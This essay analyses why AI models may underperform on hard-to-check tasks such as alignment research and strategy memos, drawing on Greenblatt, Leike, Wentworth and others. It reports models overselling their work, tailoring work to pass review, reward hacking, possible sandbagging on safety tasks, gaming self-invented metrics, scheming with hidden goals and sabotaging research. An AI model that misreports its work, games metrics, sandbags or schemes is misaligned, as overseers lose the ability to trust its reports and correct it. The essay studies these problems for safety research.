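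Canavan and colleagues tested transfer from easy to hard tasks. They trained a simple classifier on a language model's internal activity while it processed statements about which of two numbers was larger, then used the classifier to tell safe computer commands from malicious ones. It scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one, where guessing would score 0.5. Larger models may represent truth more generally, which would make transfer more likely as models improve. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and the harder task still had right answers.

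A more direct experiment would give extra reinforcement learning on mathematics and code to only one of two identical copies of a model. Experts would then grade research proposals from both without knowing which copy wrote each one. They would need enough time to find serious flaws, since the extra training might also make weak proposals more persuasive.

### Research agents with a measurable target

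Anthropic's automated alignment researchers are AI agents that research how to make models safe. Such agents could in principle look for better elicitation methods. At the early stage of automation that Bowkis and colleagues describe, people choose a metric, such as the performance gap recovered, and the agents try to raise it. For weak-to-strong training, an agent can propose a change, run the experiment and check whether the score improves.

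With such a target, the research becomes largely crisp, even though its purpose is to help with fuzzy tasks. The agent doesn't need good judgement about which ideas are promising if it can test many of them. But it can only test them on tasks with an answer key, because every part of the PGR calculation requires one. A high PGR in mathematics or chess would show that the agent had found a method that works there. People would still have to make a fuzzy judgement about whether the method would work on strategy memos.

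Testing many ideas can also make the best one look better than it is. Suppose an agent tries 100 methods that have no effect, and the measured PGR of each has a standard error of 3 percentage points. The best will appear to improve the PGR by about 7.5 points through luck. Researchers can correct for this by retesting on new tasks. Burns and colleagues took a similar precaution by keeping GPT-4 and about half of their language tasks out of the experiments until the end.

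Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to invent their own metrics eventually, which would make errors harder to find. An agent might propose measuring a memo's quality by counting the objections it answers. Other agents could then raise that score for months by adding weak objections and answering them. The score would also be higher on a fresh set of memos, so someone would have to read the memos closely to discover that they were no better.

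## Whether the gap will persist as models improve

Better models could narrow the gap on fuzzy tasks by helping people to grade the work, or widen it by gaining abilities that nobody knows how to bring out. The case for expecting the gap to last has four premises:

1. Developers can train a model only towards differences in quality that their graders can detect.
2. On some tasks, human judgement is systematically wrong about which work is better.
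3. Skills that models learn on checkable tasks carry over only partly to such tasks.
4. Commercial pressure falls mainly on faults that customers notice.

If all four are true, models should come close to their best work where graders are reliable and fall well short of it where they aren't. The argument also assumes that the models could do better. If a model writes poor research proposals because it doesn't know which questions matter, better elicitation won't improve them.

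### What graders can detect

The premise about detectable differences is too strong if taken literally. Fine-tuning on good novels improved GPT-4o's fiction without anyone scoring its attempts. Developers can also detect small differences by collecting more ratings. If 1,000 independent readers each have a 55% chance of picking the better of two memos, the better one would get about 550 votes, more than three standard errors above an even split.

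However, more ratings do not remove a bias that graders share. Good examples avoid this problem only if someone can recognise them, and someone must also judge whether training on them improved the model. The premise therefore holds in a narrower form, which is that developers have no reliable way to improve a model's work if their graders share a bias and no available examples are better than what the model already writes.

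### Whether better models will correct human judgement

To reduce shared bias, Bowkis and colleagues suggest training judges carefully, requiring AI agents to point out their important decisions, and using structured methods such as Delphi, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds. They doubt that these measures will be enough, because they think human judgement has basic limits.

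Better models may do more to narrow the gap, since they are also better critics. In Transformer's news article *No, alignment isn't solved*, Greenblatt says that basic scalable oversight methods, which help people supervise work they could not judge well alone, have worked better than he expected. He also says researchers have put less effort into them than he hoped.

However, better models also write more convincing work. Greenblatt suspects, in his April 2026 essay for Redwood Research, that models' ability to make work look good is improving faster than their ability to do the work, especially where the work is hard to check. He also noticed that reviewing models judged a project somewhat less accurately when the agents running it had used regular reviews to decide what to do next. The agents had in effect adapted their work to pass review, and this seemed to mislead other reviewers too.

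AI systems may also make mistakes that people don't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming, which means pursuing a hidden goal, and names the file "scheming_test.py". The model being tested could infer from the name that it is in a test. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer might not check for it.

People will probably make fewer errors on any fixed list of tasks as their tools improve. But developers will also give models harder tasks, and more capable agents can design experiments that are harder to evaluate. Quality therefore seems likely to remain hard to measure in the most ambitious work, while becoming easier to measure in an ordinary legal opinion.

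### How much partial transfer would leave

The experiments on transfer gave mixed results, so the premise that transfer is incomplete is plausible. But even partial transfer could make a model good enough for most purposes, which makes the premise less important.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, expects AI to remain much better at tasks whose results are easy to check. In a comment on *The Case Against AI Control Research* that appears to be his, he predicts that the same AI systems will make verifiable breakthroughs in other fields but produce "slop" in alignment research, meaning poor work that looks fine at first glance. He argues that hard-to-verify problems differ systematically from easy-to-verify ones, so a failure to generalise between them should be no surprise, and that reinforcement learning selects for work that appeals to evaluators' predictable biases. He adds that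 AI already does its most impressive work in mathematics and programming competitions, and does worse as checking gets harder.

That pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because tasks that are hard to check may also be harder to do, and people recognise success more readily when they can verify it.

Partial transfer can also improve a model's work while widening the gap. Suppose a model's ordinary memos deserve 5 out of 10, and modest elicitation would raise them to 7. More training on code improves its reasoning, so its ordinary memos deserve 5.5 and elicitation would now raise them to 8. Users get better memos, but the gap has grown from 2 points to 2.5.

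### What companies have a reason to fix

A participant in the discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research* challenged the premise about commercial pressure, arguing that ordinary science needs conceptual thinking, such as asking whether an experiment measures what it is supposed to. Companies that want AI scientists would therefore pay for that ability, even though no program can score it.

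This is a good reason to expect models to improve at conceptual thinking when experiments can later expose the mistakes. It applies less to what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, where neither experiments nor formal methods can check the conclusions. The pressure is also weaker when mistakes take a long time to discover. If a company takes two years to find out that a strategy memo was wrong, the developer will probably have replaced the model that wrote it.

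AI companies also want models to do research on making AI more capable. Greenblatt thinks the companies will have to overcome many of the present problems before they can fully automate that research, and he describes four ways they might do this.

| What companies might do | Effect on work that is hard to check |
|---|---|
| Collect good labels and data for capabilities tasks that are fairly easy to verify | May do little for safety research, except where it resembles ordinary machine learning |
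| Focus their research on easily checked metrics and make models extremely good at raising them | No help |
| Develop oversight methods for fairly verifiable tasks, such as those on which people mostly agree | Helps with some safety research, but falls far short of what handing it over to AI would require |
| Rely on general methods for making good behaviour carry over to new tasks | Probably solves most or all of the problem, unless the models are scheming |

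Greenblatt doesn't say how likely each route is. Collecting more data and optimising for metrics look easiest, because companies already know how to do both. General methods would help most, but they depend on advances in understanding how models generalise. Greenblatt concludes that commercial incentives may help a lot without solving the problem, because they give companies little reason to build AI that can work alone on very confusing questions, such as how to align systems far more capable than people.

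Companies could also train models on their customers' real work, which would expose more of the faults that customers care about. But Greenblatt warns that this might teach models to pursue success in the outside world over long periods, including by making sure nobody ever discovers that they cheated.

Companies will probably fix faults that soon lose them customers or slow their own research, including faults in some fuzzy work. They have much less reason to improve work whose faults stay hidden for years, so the gap is more likely to persist there.

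### Greenblatt's forecasts and the evidence since

In the same essay, Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that within a year the behaviour he had seen would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer be one of the main obstacles to using the models. He gave about a 45% chance that it would be virtually eliminated. These forecasts apply to tasks that are as difficult for the new models as his were for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, are about as hard to check, and give the model similar freedom to work alone. A model that handled his old tasks perfectly but oversold its work on harder ones would not count as a success. He was more confident that models would stop quitting early for no good reason than that they would stop overselling their work.

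He also thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks that are very hard to check, such as conceptual work. He was less sure about tasks that an expert could judge reliably only after a long review.

The two expectations are compatible, because companies could train away most of the overselling on large software projects and leave it in place on philosophical arguments. But it will be harder to tell whether he was right about the philosophical arguments, because experts disagree about them, which makes it hard both to train models on them and to confirm any improvement.

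Greenblatt's one-year forecasts run until April 2027, and there is still little evidence from newer models. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model "by a significant margin". Relying only on public documents, Greenblatt guessed that it was somewhat but not hugely better on the problems he had seen. Anthropic had also praised Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but he found that they behaved much worse than Anthropic's descriptions suggested. He also pointed out that a fixed set of tests becomes easier as models improve, while the problems appear mostly near the limit of what a model can do.

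The research papers that Kirgis and colleagues commissioned from Opus 4.8 partly fit both of his expectations, because the agents misrepresented little but still showed poor judgement.

Later posts from Redwood Research give reasons to doubt the forecasts. In November 2026, Alex Mallen, Aghyad Deeb and Greenblatt wrote that models including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol appear to reward hack because it increases their score. This suggests that a related problem persisted in newer models. It is weaker evidence about the forecasts themselves, which concerned how models behave on large, loosely specified projects.

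A week later, Alexa Pan wrote that OpenAI had disclosed that its model Astra consistently does worse on safety and alignment tasks than on capabilities tasks. The case for persistence predicts such a difference, but it could also arise because the safety tasks are harder, because the model has had less practice at them, or because it is sandbagging. Developers could narrow down the cause by comparing Astra's performance on pairs of safety and capabilities tasks that experts consider equally difficult and equally easy to check. If Astra still did worse on the safety tasks, sandbagging or a lack of practice would be a more likely explanation than poor grading.

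### Leike's more hopeful view

Jan Leike was more optimistic about alignment than he had ever been when he wrote *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026. Anthropic measures alignment by having one model try to provoke bad behaviour in another and a third judge the result. By this measure, its models improved considerably between May and November 2025, and fairly simple changes to training were very effective. Leike calls the measure very imperfect, but the best available.

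He thinks researchers need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. They would not need to align a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) themselves. The model would not have to be strong at every fuzzy task, because researchers have found ways to measure progress in several areas, such as weak-to-strong training. If models lacked research taste, developers could fine-tune them on examples of it, or have them try many ideas, select the most interesting results and repeat those experiments many times.

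These are sensible ways to save researchers' time, but some still rely on judgement, since someone has to decide which results are interesting. Repeating an experiment will expose a lucky result, but it won't show that the experiment measured the wrong thing.

Leike says his team spent much of 2025 working on hard fuzzy tasks, with little success, and doesn't really know why. The team's best guess is that the fuzzy tasks it has labels for don't benefit from reasoning. For example, if people label memos according to their first impressions, a model gains nothing by thinking about the memos for longer. If so, the team's methods might work better on tasks where careful thought changes the answer, but good labels for those tasks are scarce.

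The reader who commented that crisp tasks contain too many fuzzy decisions to double-check also warned that automated research could go wrong because copies of one model may all make the same mistake. Human science usually avoids this problem because research groups make different mistakes and criticise one another.

Leike himself appears to have written the reply to this comment, since it is written on behalf of the same team and repeats the post's admission about fuzzy tasks. He agreed that shared errors are a concern, but expected people to keep evaluating the important results for some time, which would let them notice such errors and change their prompts to avoid them. He thought most fuzzy decisions "arguably don't matter that much". He also called better elicitation on fuzzy tasks one of the biggest weak points in the plan to automate alignment research, and said he would love to see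 more people work on it.

He is probably right that most of the decisions, such as the choice of colours in a graph, matter little. But if ten decisions in a thousand can ruin a project, people have to know which ten to check, and identifying them is itself a fuzzy task. Continued human review will catch shared errors that people can recognise, but not those the reviewers would make themselves.

Leike's strongest reply was that automating research at a human level doesn't require models to go far beyond human ability, so developers can collect examples from alignment researchers. Good examples would help even if nobody could grade the model's own attempts. The reader answered that fast research would soon take models beyond those examples. A model that produces many papers' worth of results in a week will develop its own sense of which ideas are productive, and it may be unable to explain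 it. People would then have to let the model choose the research direction or accept much slower progress.

### What follows if the gap lasts

A lasting gap would make models look less capable than they are. If a model wrote weak plans in testing, evaluators might conclude that it could not organise a complicated fraud, and its developer might then release it with light safeguards. A criminal with a better prompt could get better plans from the model than the evaluators did.

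Research would also speed up unevenly. Let $j$ be the share of a project's time that goes on judgement, and suppose that AI makes everything else $s$ times faster. The whole project then becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{j + (1-j)/s}$$

If judgement takes 5% of a project's time and AI does the rest 20 times as fast, the project runs about 10 times as fast. If judgement takes half the project's time, the project runs only 1.9 times as fast, and no speedup of the rest could make it more than twice as fast.

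Leike observes that decisions of taste take very little of his team's time, which would put its work near the 5% case. Judgement would then take about half of the remaining time, so further progress would depend heavily on improving it. Work on conceptual questions would gain much less from the start.

AI tools have already brought some gains. In an informal poll in late 2025, managers of Anthropic's alignment teams said they would give up 10 to 25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools.

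Greenblatt thinks that apparent-success-seeking currently hurts safety research only modestly more than capabilities research, but he expects the difference to grow as companies fix the faults that matter most commercially. Models' failure to try on conceptual work already seems to him to hurt safety research much more than capabilities research. He adds that underelicitation makes it more dangerous to get useful safety work from models. If a model does less than it could, developers need a more capable one to get the same help, and the risk of scheming depends more on a model's general ability than on how hard it tries.

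The risk is greatest if people hand most safety research over to AI. Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people estimate the probability that the next one is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, the company deploys the new agents. Later research might correct a mistaken estimate only after the company had deployed a misaligned system. If five successive assessments each had an independent 95% chance of being right, all five would be right only 77% of the time.

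Greenblatt calls the hope behind such a handover a "Basin of Good Deference", in which trustworthy AI systems make each later generation more trustworthy. This would require the first systems to make good decisions about risks and priorities, the open-ended questions on which he finds current models weakest.

Carlsmith suggests that developers first automate the alignment research that experiments and formal methods can check, do a huge amount of it, and then use the results to help automate conceptual research. This order would be safer if the checkable research improved people's ability to evaluate conceptual research.

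### Slopolis and Wentworth's earlier warning

Greenblatt uses "Slopolis" for a future in which the biggest safety problem is poor AI work that looks good. Even highly capable AI systems would produce such work in fields where checking is hard or experts disagree, and they might not detect its flaws. He thinks people could probably notice the problem at the time, but that it might be hard to solve and that AI companies are biased against noticing it. More capable models would not necessarily help, because developers might still be unable to grade the work.

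He contrasts Slopolis with four other caricatures. In "Hackistan", models cheat blatantly, and people can often detect the cheating afterwards but struggle to stop it. In "Schemeria", people know that AI systems often have lasting goals of their own, perhaps because they have caught some systems acting on those goals. In "Lurkville", AI systems also have such goals, but they are waiting and haven't been caught. In "Easyland", good behaviour generalises well and AI systems aren't scheming.

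At the start of 2025, Greenblatt thought Hackistan might be the most likely of these. By April 2026, he considered Slopolis more likely around the time AI fully automates AI research. That view depends partly on models continuing to reason in text that people can read. He thinks models are likely to switch to forms of reasoning or memory that people can't read before AI research is fully automated. If they did, he would worry much more about scheming.

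Wentworth had raised a similar concern in January 2025 in *The Case Against AI Control Research*, which criticizes research on keeping AI systems safe even if they intentionally try to subvert safety measures. He argued that scheming by the earliest very useful systems is a relatively small part of the danger. In the scenario he considers most typical, a company asks such a system how to align a superintelligence and gets slop. Nobody can safely build a superintelligence to test the answer, so the company believes it has solved the problem and goes ahead.

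In one variation, the system flatters the alignment team by finding clever arguments for the team's favourite ideas. In another, a researcher correctly concludes that the system isn't scheming, but the system's research may still be wrong.

Buck Shlegeris, a leading proponent of control research at Redwood Research, accepted that control has limits but replied that stopping early systems from escaping or sabotaging research would still reduce the risk substantially. The disagreement depended on how likely early systems are to scheme and how hard scheming would be to fix, which neither of them settled. Scheming would still be dangerous alongside slop, because scheming models could hide deliberate sabotage among honest poor work.

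One commenter objected that an AI with a human researcher's ability would know when its work was slop. Wentworth replied that a very strong pretrained model might write excellent research from one prompt and poor research from another, because the second prompt led it to predict what less competent people would write and gave it no particular reason to predict what an expert would say. This would be a clear case of underelicitation, since a different prompt alone would improve the work.

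Wentworth's story requires the company to trust the answer. Greenblatt is more optimistic than Wentworth that some employees would notice the problem and that countermeasures would help. Researchers who have dealt with slop for years might also be more suspicious, but they could not identify which parts of the AI research were wrong from general suspicion alone, and they might be in a hurry.

### If the gap closes suddenly

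Wentworth qualifies his prediction because he guesses that strong AI still needs an advance as important as the transformer, the network design behind current language models. If so, he thinks extrapolating from today's models makes much less sense.

Even a smaller advance could close the gap quickly. Once someone found the right method, developers could apply it to existing models without paying to pretrain new ones. Other people could do the same with any model whose parameters are public.

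Suppose a model can complete programming tasks that take a person eight hours but only planning tasks that take two, and both lengths double every six months. A method that brought its planning up to the level of its programming would give it a year's progress in planning at once. Safety research might benefit more than most other work because it depends heavily on judgement. But companies would already have deployed models with safeguards they chose based on the earlier, weaker results.

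A sudden improvement is plausible, since a small amount of good data sometimes had a large effect in the fine-tuning experiments on fiction and on password-locked models. Leike's experience is evidence against this, because a well-equipped team worked on hard fuzzy tasks for much of a year and made little progress. The gap might also close one field at a time, as developers find good examples for each.

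A sudden improvement could also be an illusion, because a method that only made strategy memos more persuasive would raise readers' ratings just as much.
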